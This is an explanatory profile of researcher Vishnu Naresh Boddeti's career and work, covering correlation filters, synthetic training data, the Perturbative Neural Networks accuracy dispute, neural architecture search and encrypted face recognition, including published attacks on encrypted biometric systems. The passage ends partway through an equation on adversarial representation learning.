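# Vishnu Naresh Boddeti: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Michigan State's Human Analysis Lab

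## Career: Madras, Carnegie Mellon and Michigan State

Vishnu Naresh Boddeti is a computer scientist at Michigan State University who works on computer vision, machine learning and biometrics. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2012, stayed as a postdoctoral fellow, and now runs the Human Analysis Lab at Michigan State. His early papers are mostly about matching images of faces, eyes and vehicles. His later papers cover the automatic design of neural networks, privacy and fairness in recognition systems, and the contents of large public collections of web images.

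Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video, such as what objects a picture shows and where they are. Biometrics means recognising people by measured traits such as the face or the iris, and the two fields overlap when the trait is captured as an image. A biometric system may check whether two images show the same person (verification), as a phone does when it unlocks, or find one person among many on file (identification).

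Much of Boddeti's research concerns representations, the lists of numbers that models produce from images so that a computer can compare or classify the images. A typical face recognition system finds the face in a picture, lines it up in a standard position, and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of, say, 128 or 512 numbers. If the distance between two lists is below a chosen threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person's. Loosening the threshold raises the false accept rate, which is the share of strangers the system accepts, but tightening it makes the system reject more of the right people.

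The same numbers can also contain information unrelated to the task. A second program can often work out a person's gender or race from a list computed to recognise their face. Much of Boddeti's work on privacy and fairness starts from this problem.

### Madras and Carnegie Mellon

Boddeti has a BTech in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and a master's degree and doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon, according to an older Michigan State University staff profile titled *Vishnu Boddeti*. His doctoral adviser was Vijayakumar Bhagavatula, who publishes as B. V. K. Vijaya Kumar, and his thesis is titled "Advances in Correlation Filters: Vector Features, Structured Prediction and Shape Alignment".

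The adviser's name and the thesis title come from Academic Tree's *Vishnu N. Boddeti*, an entry in an online genealogy of researchers that its users edit, so they deserve a little caution. The publication record fits, though: Vijaya Kumar is a co-author on at least six of the ten papers in the entry, and most of the ten are about correlation filters. (A correlation filter is a template designed to give a sharp peak where it matches an image and a low response elsewhere.)

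The subject also explains how an electrical engineer came to work on faces. Correlation filters were first used mainly for automatic target recognition, and researchers later applied them to object detection, tracking and biometric matching. Boddeti described this history in the abstract of a talk he gave as a postdoctoral fellow, which appears in *VASC Seminar*, a notice from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The talk took place in January, and the biography in the notice lists an award from autumn 2013, so he gave the talk, and was still a postdoc, in January 2014 at the earliest.

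His papers from the Carnegie Mellon years and just after cover a wider range than his thesis title suggests. A 2013 paper with Vijaya Kumar uses correlation filters to bind information to an image pattern and later retrieve it. In biometrics, this method can tie a cryptographic key to a person's face or iris, so that only that person can retrieve the key. Other papers cover refining the position of facial landmarks, estimating the three-dimensional pose of vehicles, and recognising people from the periocular region (the skin and features around the eye). A 2018 journal article, with H. Hattori as first author, describes how to use synthetic images to build a pedestrian detector for a specific surveillance camera.

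### Michigan State and the Human Analysis Lab

Boddeti was an associate professor in August 2026, according to the Michigan State University engineering college's directory (*Vishnu Boddeti*). The older profile still lists him as an assistant professor. Neither page gives a date for his arrival or promotion. The seminar notice rules out a move before January 2014, and he was at Michigan State by 2020, when a paper on neural architecture search by Lu, Sreekumar and colleagues listed the university as his affiliation.

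According to the older profile, he builds "computational models for analyzing human attributes, behaviors and interactions from data". That fits the Human Analysis Lab's name but is narrower than what the lab has released. Its website lists 27 projects and pieces of code, several of which have nothing to do with people.

Some of the work on the list dates from Boddeti's time at Carnegie Mellon, including a correlation filter library, the key-binding project, and a project on iris recognition with wavefront coding. Wavefront coding is an optical technique that keeps an image usable over a wider range of distances, so the person doesn't have to stand in exactly the right spot. RainMon, a system for mining streams of measurements from monitoring equipment, is an outlier on the list.

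A second body of code, on neural networks themselves, includes two versions of NSGA-Net, which searches for good network designs by imitating evolution, and MUXConv, which redesigns a standard building block of image networks. RankGAN generates faces, and 3DFaceFill fills in missing parts of a face in a picture.

The privacy and fairness releases form a more continuous series. Three, from papers published in 2019 and 2021, implement methods for learning representations that do not reveal a sensitive attribute, a trait such as race or gender on which a model's output or representation should not depend. Two more are for matching faces and searching images under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Readers can therefore check the reported results for many of these methods by running the released code.

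One of the lab's papers on LAION, a family of public datasets of image addresses and captions collected from the web, acknowledges grant 2147116 from the US National Science Foundation.

Two recent papers move further from biometrics. *InPhyRe* (2025) is about physical reasoning in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) is about models that produce new data by combining parts, when the training data is stored in several separate places.

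### Students and collaborators

Some people who worked closely with Boddeti were formally doctoral students of other advisers. One was Zhichao Lu, the first author of NSGA-Net, who received a doctorate from Michigan State in August 2020 under Kalyanmoy Deb, a specialist in evolutionary optimisation, according to Lu's page at City University of Hong Kong. Lu then went to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, became an assistant professor at Sun Yat-sen University in 2022, and moved to City University of Hong Kong in October 2023.

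Anil K. Jain, one of the best-known researchers in biometrics, advised Sixue Gong's 2021 thesis, *Face Recognition*. But Gong also thanks Boddeti and Xiaoming Liu in it for being "like co-advisors", and says the thesis would not have been possible without their guidance.

In part of that thesis, Gong asked how many numbers a face representation needs. A list of 512 numbers may vary in fewer than 512 independent ways, just as a sheet of paper stays two-dimensional when rolled up. The number of independent ways is called the intrinsic dimensionality. To estimate it, Gong linked each image to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links, as if following the rolled sheet instead of jumping between its layers. The estimate is the dimension whose expected pattern of distances best fits the measured one. Gong then trained a neural network to map the long lists into the smaller space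 while preserving the distances between images. Boddeti's lab released the code for a 2019 paper on the same question.

In the next chapter, Gong estimates a representation's capacity, the number of different people it can tell apart. Gong treats the representations of all faces as filling a large ellipsoid, and those of any single person as filling a small one inside it, since no two photographs of someone give exactly the same numbers. The size of the small ellipsoid depends on how uncertain the representation is and on the false accept rate one will tolerate. Dividing the large volume by the small one gives an upper limit on capacity.

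On IJB-C, a benchmark of faces in uncontrolled photographs and video, the limit was about 27,000 people for a model called FaceNet and 84,000 for one called SphereFace, at a false accept rate of 1%. Those are small numbers for a technology that governments use on whole populations, and 1% is a lenient setting; the capacity falls towards zero as the permitted error does. But Gong assumed that the representations follow normal distributions, to keep the problem tractable, and both models are now old. The figures are more useful for comparing representations than for telling how many people a system can handle before face recognition stops working.

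The thesis then addresses demographic bias, in which recognition systems make fewer errors on some groups than on others, and proposes two methods of reducing the gap. The lab's list has no code for either method, which leaves only the acknowledgement, and that is weak evidence for crediting them to Boddeti.

Lan Wang, one of Boddeti's students, was working with him at Michigan State in 2024 and also did a research internship that year.

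His collaborators fall into fairly distinct groups. From Carnegie Mellon, his recurring co-authors besides Vijaya Kumar are A. Rodriguez, J. A. Fernandez and J. M. Smereka on correlation filters, and K. M. Kitani on face alignment. At Michigan State, he worked on designing networks with the evolutionary computation researchers Deb, Erik Goodman and Wolfgang Banzhaf, with Lu as first author. Jain and Liu work in biometrics and vision, where the university is strong. The grouping matters when assigning credit for the first NSGA-Net paper, because Boddeti is third of its seven authors and its evolutionary methods were the speciality of Lu's supervisor.

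### Awards

Boddeti has two awards on record, and both appear to be paper prizes shared with co-authors rather than personal honours. The earlier is the best paper award at BTAS 2013, a biometrics conference held in Washington that autumn. The Robotics Institute credits him with the award in a notice that omits the paper's title.

The most likely candidate is "Maximum-Margin Coupled Mappings for Cross-Domain Matching", by S. Siena, Boddeti and Vijaya Kumar. It is the only paper by Boddeti in the proceedings' table of contents (IEEE, 2013). The paper is about matching images from different sources, such as a sharp photograph on file and a low-resolution one from a camera, or iris scans from two sensors. The method learns a separate mapping for each source into a common space, where it tries to keep a wide margin between pairs that show the same person and pairs that do not. Researchers had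 mainly used such coupled mappings for faces at different resolutions, and Siena, Boddeti and Vijaya Kumar showed that theirs also worked across sensors.

The University of Maryland (2013) reported that a different paper, on how facial identities spread through a social network, won the Digital Signal Corporation Best Paper Award at the same conference. That award carried a sponsor's name, so BTAS probably gave more than one best paper award, and both accounts could be correct. The exact name of Boddeti's award remains uncertain.

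*NSGA-NET* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2019) won the later award, the "EML Best Paper Award" at that year's Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO), according to the lab's page for the paper. EML presumably stands for evolutionary machine learning, one of the conference's tracks, so the award would be for the best paper in that track, not the whole conference. Boddeti shares it with six co-authors.

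## Methods for recognising images, tested on benchmarks

Much of Boddeti's work follows the usual pattern in computer vision of proposing a method and comparing its scores with those of its rivals on a standard dataset. The work in this section ranges from correlation filters, the subject of his thesis, to programs that design neural networks. It all dates from 2020 or earlier, so the scores show how much a method added at the time but are a poor guide to what recognition systems can do now.

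### Correlation filters and the wrap-around error

To apply a correlation filter, a computer places a small grid of numbers, called the template, over one spot in an image. It multiplies each template value by the pixel beneath it, adds the products and records the sum as the response at that spot. Then it slides the template one pixel and repeats. For a single row of pixels $x$ and a template $h$, the response at shift $k$ is $c(k)=\sum_n x(n+k)\,h(n)$.

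If the template matches the object, the responses peak at the object's location, and the sharpness of the peak gives a measure of confidence. The object doesn't have to be centred in the image or cut out of it first.

Choosing the numbers in the template is the difficult part. One well-known design, the MACE filter (minimum average correlation energy), fixes the response at the centre of each training image, usually at 1 for the right object, and makes the total energy of the responses as small as possible. This shrinks the responses around the centre, leaving a spike there. Another design, MOSSE (minimum output sum of squared error), starts from the response the engineer wants, such as 1 at the object and 0 elsewhere. The computer then finds the template whose actual responses are closest to it.

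Engineers usually do these calculations with Fourier transforms, which rewrite an image as a sum of waves, because this is much faster. Correlating two 128 by 128 pixel images directly takes on the order of 268 million multiplications, while using Fourier transforms takes a few hundred thousand. But multiplying two transforms gives circular correlation instead of ordinary linear correlation. In circular correlation, whatever runs off one edge of the image comes back at the opposite edge.

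For the signal (1, 0, 1) and the template (1, 1, 0), linear correlation gives a response of 1 at shifts −1, 0, 1 and 2. It correctly shows no peak, because the signal has no two 1s side by side. Circular correlation has only three shifts, so it adds the response at shift −1 to the one at shift 2, giving 1, 1, 2. The 2 is a false peak caused by the signal's last and first values, which are adjacent only when the signal is treated as a ring.

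The usual remedy is to pad the signal and the template with zeros, here to five places, so that nothing overlaps. This works for a finished template but fails while the computer is still solving for one, because it may put nonzero values in the padded places. If it arrives at (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the signal is padded to (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), circular correlation again gives 2 at shift 2, where linear correlation gives 1.

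Earlier researchers had noticed the error and proposed designing the template without Fourier transforms, but this was slow. In *Zero-Aliasing Correlation Filters for Object Recognition* (2015), Fernandez, Boddeti and colleagues kept the transforms and added conditions that force the template to be zero at every padded position. If the template should have $N$ values and the transform has $N_F$, the conditions are $h(n)=0$ for $N \le n < N_F$. The overlap, which engineers call aliasing, disappears completely once $N_F$ is at least $2N-1$. Each $h(n)$ is a weighted sum of the filter's Fourier coefficients, so the new conditions are linear equations that the computer can solve together with the existing ones.

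They first checked this on heartbeat recordings of 301 samples each, using a template computed the slow way as the reference. As they added padding, the new template got closer to the reference and matched it at 300 extra samples, as expected from the theory. The conventional MACE template remained very different from the reference however much padding they used.

The main face recognition test used 8 to 88 images of each of 410 people from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a standard collection. Fernandez and colleagues built one filter per person from a random quarter of that person's images, applied every filter to every remaining image, and repeated this for three random splits. Besides MACE and MOSSE, they tested OTSDF, which is MACE with more tolerance for noise, and MMCF, which uses the idea of a wide margin between classes from support vector machines. The equal error rate in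 the table is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

| Filter | Correct identification, conventional | Correct identification, zero-aliasing | Equal error rate, conventional | Equal error rate, zero-aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 52.73% | 78.98% | 15.23% | 9.46% |
| MOSSE | 86.87% | 93.78% | 7.35% | 5.02% |
| MMCF | 91.96% | 94.52% | 2.52% | 1.80% |
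| OTSDF | 93.23% | 94.95% | 2.43% | 1.79% |

Each row compares a filter with its own corrected version, so the results are good evidence that the wrap-around error hurt performance. The size of the effect varied by filter. Correction raised MACE's score by 26 points but OTSDF's by less than two, though that smaller gain still removed about a quarter of OTSDF's identification errors. Conventional OTSDF performed nearly as well as corrected MOSSE.

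Results on the other tests were mostly similar, with a few ties. On infrared video of eight vehicles, MMCF rose from 63.2% to 73.5% correct recognition after a round of retraining on false alarms, while OTSDF stayed at 58.1%. On a set of object shapes, one filter went from 76.74% to 76.70%, which is practically no change.

The correction adds no computation when the filter is in use, but it makes designing the filter much more demanding. A training image of 128 by 128 pixels with full padding adds 48,641 equations, and a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory could only handle images up to about 50 by 50 pixels. Fernandez and colleagues therefore also gave an iterative method, which improves the filter a little, converts it back to an ordinary template, sets the padded places to zero, and repeats. On a smaller face dataset, the iterative method and the exact solution both reached 89.5% accuracy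 for OTSDF.

Using less padding was a riskier shortcut. With the smallest amount tested, OTSDF fell to 70.75% on that dataset, well below the conventional filter's 83.75%.

### A pedestrian detector built without real pedestrians

All of these filters need training images of what they are meant to find. A newly installed surveillance camera hasn't recorded any yet, and a detector trained on photographs from elsewhere may do badly if the new camera points steeply down from a roof. As a postdoc, Boddeti worked on this problem with Hironori Hattori, Kris Kitani and Takeo Kanade. In *Learning scene-specific pedestrian detectors without real data*, Hattori, Boddeti and colleagues (2015) used the scene's geometry and a database of simulated pedestrians to work out what pedestrians would look like there before any had appeared.

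*Visual Compiler* (Lee, Weng and colleagues, 2016), again co-authored by Boddeti, extended the method and described in detail how the images were produced. The system starts from one picture of the scene, the camera's parameters and a rough plan of where people can walk, where obstacles would hide them and where the walls are. From these it builds a simple three-dimensional model with a flat floor, flat walls and boxes for obstacles. Graphics software then places virtual people at every position where a person could stand. The 139 figures differ in gender, ethnicity and clothing colour, and appear in postures from standing to running, facing in all directions.

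The rendered people have the right size, viewing angle and lens distortion for their position. Their labels contain no mistakes and need no manual annotation, because the software itself places every figure and limb. People near the camera look very different from those far away, so the system trains a separate model for each region of the picture.

The 2015 detector used a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on hand-designed image features. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that also estimates body pose and outlines each person. They trained it only on synthetic images, in which all the figures wore skin-tight clothes, and compared it with existing detectors and pose estimators trained on real photographs. It did better on both real and synthetic images, which they called surprising because the common view was that synthetic data alone was not enough.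 They could judge the outlines only by eye because the test data had no correct outlines to compare with.

The comparison was with off-the-shelf, general-purpose systems, so the result supports the claim that training on synthetic images of the target scene can work better than training on real images of other scenes. It does not show how the method would compare with a detector trained on plenty of real, labelled footage from the same camera, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

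Hattori, Lee and colleagues (2018) followed with a journal version, *Synthesizing a Scene-Specific Pedestrian Detector and Pose Estimator for Static Video Surveillance*. The 2016 paper already lists Boddeti's affiliation as Michigan State, which narrows down when he moved there.

### Perturbative Neural Networks and the dispute over them

A convolutional neural network also slides small templates over an image, but it learns thousands of them from data and stacks them in layers, so that later templates work on the responses of earlier ones. In 2017 Boddeti, Felix Juefei-Xu and Marios Savvides proposed a network whose templates were random and fixed. It learned only how to combine their responses, and still scored 92.99% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

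Juefei-Xu, Boddeti and Savvides (2018), in *Perturbative Neural Networks*, then asked whether a network needs the templates at all. Their replacement, the perturbation layer, adds fixed random noise to its input, sets negative results to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what is left:

$$y^t=\sum_i \max(0,\;x^i+N^i)\,V_i^t$$

Here $x^i$ is an input channel, $N^i$ a fixed noise mask of the same size, and $V_i^t$ a learned weight for output channel $t$. If a pixel has value 0.5 and two masks add 0.2 and −0.7 to it, the sums are 0.7 and −0.2. The negative sum becomes 0, so the layer's output at that pixel is 0.7 times the first weight, and neighbouring pixels don't affect it. With one mask per channel, the layer has a ninth as many learned weights as a layer of 3-by-3 templates.

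Two mathematical arguments support the design. First, for any given image, there are weights that make the noisy layer reproduce the output of a convolution, exactly or approximately. Second, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the output of a convolution is roughly the central pixel plus a small remainder that averages zero and behaves statistically like noise.

On CIFAR-10, Juefei-Xu and colleagues reported 94.05% accuracy for a 50-layer version, against 93.57% for an ordinary ResNet. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, they reported 71.84% for an 18-layer version, against 69.57% for the ordinary one. But the 18-layer ImageNet results don't support the paper's claims of equal accuracy and fewer parameters at the same time. The version that scored 71.84% used 256 masks per layer and had slightly more parameters than a 34-layer ResNet, which scored 73.27%.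 With 128 masks, it had fewer parameters than the ordinary 18-layer network, but its accuracy fell to 61.74%.

In the autumn of 2018, a Reddit user, Michael Klachko, wrote that the released code miscalculated test accuracy and that this invalidated all the results. Juefei-Xu, the first author, replied that the team was rerunning everything and would retract the paper if the new results were far worse, according to Synced's *CVPR Paper Controversy; ML Community Reviews Peer Review* (2018).

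The error was in how the code averaged accuracy. It kept a running figure, made up of 70% of its previous value and 30% of the accuracy on the latest small batch, instead of counting the correct answers over the whole test set. About two thirds of the final figure therefore depended on the last three batches, so reporting the best figure from many rounds of training tends to select a round in which those batches happened to score well. Klachko (2018), in *Perturbative Neural Networks (PNN)*, found that in one run the code would report 90.53% when the true accuracy was 85.91%.

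Klachko then reimplemented the method and ran several versions on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy calculated properly:

- An ordinary 18-layer ResNet, cut down to the same number of parameters, scored 91.8%.
- The perturbative network scored 85.7%, or 86.2% with smaller templates in its first layer.
- The same network with the noise removed scored 85.5%.
- A version with noise in every layer, including the first, scored 72.6%.

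The run without noise is the most damaging of these. If the network does almost as well without the noise, then the noise isn't replacing convolution, and nearly all of the accuracy comes from the learned weights and the one ordinary convolution left in the first layer. The control isn't perfect, since Klachko used a different learning rate and batch size for it.

Klachko also objected to the mathematics, and these objections are sound. The weights that reproduce a convolution depend on the image, so weights that work for one image may not work for another. The remainder in a real convolution depends on the neighbouring pixels, which is how a template detects an edge or a corner. Random noise with the same average and spread contains no information about those pixels.

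Juefei-Xu replied in full on 24 November 2018. He attributed the gap of about five points to Klachko's settings, chiefly the optimisation method and a noise level of 0.5, where Juefei-Xu had used 0.1. With Juefei-Xu's settings, the 18-layer network reached 90.35%. He conceded that a wrong default in the smoothing function had affected what he called a very small portion of the paper's experiments, but said that the resulting drop was small and that more noise masks could offset it.

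Juefei-Xu (2018) was franker about the public code. In *PyTorch implementation of CVPR'18*, he wrote that the default had produced "higher-than-actual accuracy" and had misled him into releasing a weaker variant of the network. The page had listed an accuracy of about 92–93% on CIFAR-10.

The reply shows that settings matter and that the method can score higher than Klachko's 86%. It gives weaker support to the paper's main claim, because 90.35% is still below the 91.8% of Klachko's ordinary network, and Juefei-Xu gave no score for a network without noise under the new settings. That comparison would have answered the strongest criticism. He also confirmed that the networks in the paper kept an ordinary convolution in the first layer. When he put noise there too, his best reported score was 85.92%.

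Juefei-Xu promised to update the preprint. There is no sign that he did, or that the authors retracted it, and the June 2018 text still has the original figures. No one outside the dispute appears to have settled it with a full set of matched experiments. On the evidence from both sides, the network works reasonably well, but the claim that noise can replace convolution remains unproven. Boddeti was the second of the three authors, and Juefei-Xu wrote the public replies.

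### NSGA-Net and its successors

In neural architecture search, a program tries many network designs and keeps the good ones, whereas the perturbation layer was one person's idea. Boddeti developed one such program, NSGA-Net, with Lu and Deb. It is named after the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, Deb's method for problems with several conflicting goals.

A larger network usually makes fewer mistakes but needs more arithmetic for each image, which matters on a phone. NSGA-Net measures this arithmetic in FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations, and looks for networks that no other network beats on both error and FLOPs. It doesn't combine the two into one score, which would require someone to decide in advance how much computing a percentage point of error is worth.

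Suppose the search has produced three networks (the figures are invented). A has an error of 5% and needs 100 million operations, B has 4% and needs 300 million, and C has 6% and needs 200 million. C can be discarded because A is more accurate and needs fewer operations. B is more accurate than A but needs more operations, so both stay. The result of a search is a set of networks like A and B, from which a user with a small device can choose A and a user with a server can choose B.

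Lu and colleagues divided the search into three steps. The program starts with a population of designs based on what researchers know from building networks by hand. It then explores by crossover, which combines parts of two designs, and mutation, which makes random changes to one. Finally, it fits a Bayesian network to all the designs tried so far and uses this statistical model of which choices tend to occur together to propose new designs. Without the last step, the search would lose most of the information from the designs it rejected.

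On CIFAR-10, Boddeti and his colleagues reported an error rate on par with the best search methods of 2018, using orders of magnitude less computing for the search. The reduction in computing was the more important claim, because training so many candidate networks took more computing than most university groups had. The error rate also doesn't reflect the advantage of getting a range of networks from a single run.

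The Human Analysis Lab's code list includes two successors from 2020. NSGANetV2 adds surrogates to the evolutionary search. These quickly predict how accurate a design will be, replacing a slower measurement, so that the program can focus its training time on the most promising candidates. Neural Architecture Transfer reuses what has already been trained instead of starting a new search for every new task.

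## Privacy and fairness: mathematical results and encrypted systems

A face representation can reveal the face itself, as well as traits such as gender and race. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures of people from stored representations. People whose representations leak can't change their faces as they would a password.

Boddeti has worked on two ways to protect sensitive information in a representation. One is to encrypt the representation, which hides all of it, but only from people without the key. The other is to train the representation to leave out a sensitive attribute, which protects only that attribute and only partially, but does so against everyone.

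### Matching faces without decrypting them

With ordinary encryption, a server has to decrypt a stored representation before comparing it with a new one. Homomorphic encryption removes the need to decrypt, and it suits face matching because the comparison uses only multiplication and addition. If two representations have length 1, their similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

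Boddeti used an encryption scheme that handles only whole numbers, so the user's device rounds first. At a precision of 0.01, the two vectors become (60, 80) and (80, 60). The device encrypts them, and the server multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers to get an encrypted 9,600, without learning any of the values. The device decrypts the result and divides by 10,000 to get 0.96.

The main obstacle was speed. An earlier system by other researchers needed 48.7 MB for each representation of 512 numbers and 12.8 seconds for each comparison. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) reduced these to 16 KB and 2.45 milliseconds, largely by packing all 512 numbers into one encrypted block and multiplying them in a single operation. The server can't extract individual products from a block to add them, so it rotates the block and adds the rotated copy to the original.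 In the example, the products are (0.48, 0.48), and one rotation and addition gives (0.96, 0.96). The comparison still takes about 700 times as long as an unencrypted one.

Encryption did not reduce the system's accuracy. On LFW, a standard set of face photographs from the web, the system accepted 96.74% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 0.1%, with or without encryption. Coarse rounding, to a precision of 0.1, lowered this figure to 94.72%. On the harder IJB-A set, the system accepted only 30.40% of genuine pairs using the same representation, with or without encryption.

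The private key stays on the user's device. The server stores the encrypted representation with an identity label that it can read, and returns an encrypted score for the device to decrypt. An attacker who takes over the device therefore gets the key and the user's face images. The security analysis assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. The system offers no protection against a device that falsely reports a match.

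### HERS and the search of large galleries

Identification is much more demanding, because the server has to compare the new face with everyone on file. With the 2018 method, a search of 100 million people would take over 38 hours on ten processor cores and need 9 TB of memory. *HERS* (Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti, 2020) changed how the numbers are packed. One block holds the first number of every person's representation, the next holds everyone's second number, and so on.

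Suppose the two people on file have representations (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.6, 0.8). The server multiplies the block of first numbers, (0.8, 0), by 0.6 and the block of second numbers, (0.6, 1), by 0.8. Adding the results gives both people's scores at once, (0.96, 0.8), without any shifting. A real block covers 4,096 people.

Search time now grows with the length of the representation, so Engelsma and colleagues also shortened the representation. They improved the neural network mapping from Gong's work on intrinsic dimensionality, partly by training it on the pairs whose distances it distorted most. The accuracy figures below are the share of searches in which the right person ranked first.

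| Numbers per person | Time to search 100 million | Memory | Accuracy, faces (1 million on file) | Accuracy, fingerprints (100 million on file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 12,120 s | 2,200 GB | 81.4% | – |
| 128 | 2,960 s | 550 GB | 79.0% | – |
| 64 | 1,480 s | 280 GB | 67.9% | 92.3% |
| 32 | 740 s | 140 GB | – | 92.2% |

The fastest searches are therefore for fingerprints, and the 100 million prints on file were synthetic. Faces do not compress as well. With 128 numbers per face, searching 100 million faces would take about 49 minutes, and the accuracy tests covered only a million.

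For fingerprints, Engelsma and colleagues cut the time to 500 seconds with a two-stage search. The server first uses 16 numbers per person to find 10,000 candidates, then ranks those with the full 192. This matches the accuracy of a full search but requires a second encrypted copy of the gallery, which takes up another 9 TB.

These timings are now well out of date. *Encrypted Biometric Systems*, a set of slides from Boddeti's lab at Michigan State University, reports searching 10 million representations, each made up of 512 numbers, in 3 seconds on a single graphics processor. Other groups have made similar progress. In *IDFace*, Kim et al. (2025) searched a million encrypted faces in 126 milliseconds, about twice the time of an unencrypted search. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026) reports running a complete protocol in under a second with up to 32,768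 people on file.

### What a similarity score gives away

In HERS, too, the client holds the key. The encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not comparison, so the client decrypts the score for every person on file and tells the server which is highest. Engelsma and colleagues argued that the client could safely see the scores, because working back from them to a face representation would require the unencrypted gallery.

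That argument fails if the attacker already knows some of the representations being compared. Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.8). An attacker who learns that it scores 0.6 against (1, 0) and 0.8 against (0, 1) has recovered all of it.

*Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (2025) describes such an attack on representations of 512 numbers and identifies HERS and the 2018 system as vulnerable. The attacker is a service provider who holds the key, receives the scores legitimately, and submits computer-generated faces. Between 50 and 192 scores were enough to recover a representation that passed the system's check every time, even at strict thresholds. Gender classifiers did at most 13 percentage points worse on the recovered representations than on the originals.

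This is a serious objection because the attacker follows the protocol, so the attack works under the assumptions on which the two systems base their security. The paper's remedy is to compare the score with the threshold while the score is still encrypted, and to release only the decision.

### CryptoFace

*CryptoFace* (Ao and Boddeti, 2025) moved the threshold step and the neural network that turns an image into a representation into the encrypted calculation. In the earlier systems, the user's device had to run that network. With *CryptoFace*, the device encrypts the image and the server does the rest.

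Running a neural network on encrypted data is hard because an encrypted number can go through only so many multiplications in a row before decryption fails. The server can refresh the number with an operation called bootstrapping, but this takes about a hundred times as long as an encrypted multiplication. One network that Ao and Boddeti used for comparison needed 43 refreshes.

Ao and Boddeti cut the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, gave each patch its own shallow network, and added up the outputs. Each network needs only one refresh, and they can all run in parallel. They also replaced steps that require more than addition and multiplication with simple polynomials. To scale a representation to length 1, for example, the server would have to calculate $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the squared length. They replaced this function with a parabola that matches it at three typical values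 of $t$.

On images of 128 by 128 pixels, CryptoFace averaged 91.46% accuracy across five verification benchmarks, ranging from 83.95% on CPLFW to 98.78% on LFW. A single check took 1,446 seconds, or about 24 minutes, and used 277 GB of memory on a large cloud server. With smaller images, CryptoFace scored 89.42% in 1,364 seconds, while the most accurate rival scored 89.64% in 9,845 seconds. That is a large improvement in speed, and Ao and Boddeti call the system practical, but a 24-minute check is still too slow for uses such as unlocking a door.

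Only the client holds the key. It decrypts one number, whose sign shows whether the faces match. Ao and Boddeti conclude that a curious client cannot work out the stored representation. By their formula, however, the number is the score minus the threshold, so a client that knows the threshold can also calculate the score. The score would be hard to exploit because the client submits images and never sees the representations that the server makes from them, but this does not mathematically rule out an attack.

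Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman showed in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) that an attacker can recover a stored representation from a system's yes-or-no answers. The system accepts representations that lie within a ball around the stored one. The attacker finds an accepted representation, moves away from it in a random direction, and locates the point where the system starts to refuse. Enough of these boundary points determine the centre of the ball, which is the stored representation, just as three points on a circle determine its centre.

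For a representation of $d$ numbers, the attack takes about $1/\mathrm{FAR}+P(d+1)$ attempts, where FAR is the false accept rate and $P$ is the number of halving steps used to find each boundary point. With 512 numbers, a false accept rate of 0.1% and ten steps, that is about 6,130 attempts. Face images rebuilt from the results passed more than 98% of the time.

The attack requires a system that accepts any representation the attacker submits, and CryptoFace accepts only images. A limit on failed attempts would also slow the attack. Rahimi and colleagues therefore did not break CryptoFace. Given their result, though, the claim in the Michigan State University slides that end-to-end encryption "effectively prevents score or decision-based attacks" looks too strong.

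### Training a representation to forget

The usual way to remove a sensitive attribute is to train three neural networks together. An encoder produces the representation, a predictor uses it for the intended task, and an adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from it. In earlier versions, the encoder was trained to make the adversary assign a low probability to the true answer. But if the adversary gives the wrong gender 90% of the time, an attacker can usually recover the correct one by reversing its answers.

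Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the adversary gives to each possible answer. For an attribute with two values, a 90/10 guess has 0.47 bits of entropy and a 50/50 guess has 1 bit, the maximum. The encoder minimises the predictor's error plus a penalty, with an adjustable weight, that applies whenever the adversary's guess isn't an even split. This part of the training doesn't need the attribute's true value, so it can use images that aren't labelled with it.

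Roy and Boddeti proved that when the sensitive attribute is independent of the task, the best encoder leads a classifier to assign equal probability to each value of that attribute. When the two are related, as gender and having a beard are, no encoder can both fully hide the attribute and fully preserve the information needed for the task, and the weight on the penalty determines which aim is compromised.

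They tested the method on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, aiming to identify the person while hiding the lighting direction. After training the encoder, they froze it and trained a new adversary on its output. Identification accuracy was 89%, the same as with the older adversarial method, while the new adversary's accuracy on lighting was 40%, down from 57% with the older method. That is clearly better, but chance is about 20%, so the output still contained plenty of information about the lighting.

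Their result on German credit records is harder to trust. Roy and Boddeti reported that their maximum entropy method predicted credit risk with 86.33% accuracy, far above the 72–74% of earlier methods, and named gender as the hidden attribute. A later paper from Boddeti's group gives the same figures for the earlier methods, but lists the maximum entropy method at 72.5% and names age as the hidden attribute.

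### An exact solution, for linear adversaries

Training networks against one another can go round in circles without settling, and when it does settle there is no guarantee that the result is the best available. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, found a version of the problem that they could solve exactly. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the task and $s$ for the sensitive attribute, they looked for the encoder $E$ that solves

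$$\min_E J_y(E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_s(E)\ge\alpha$$

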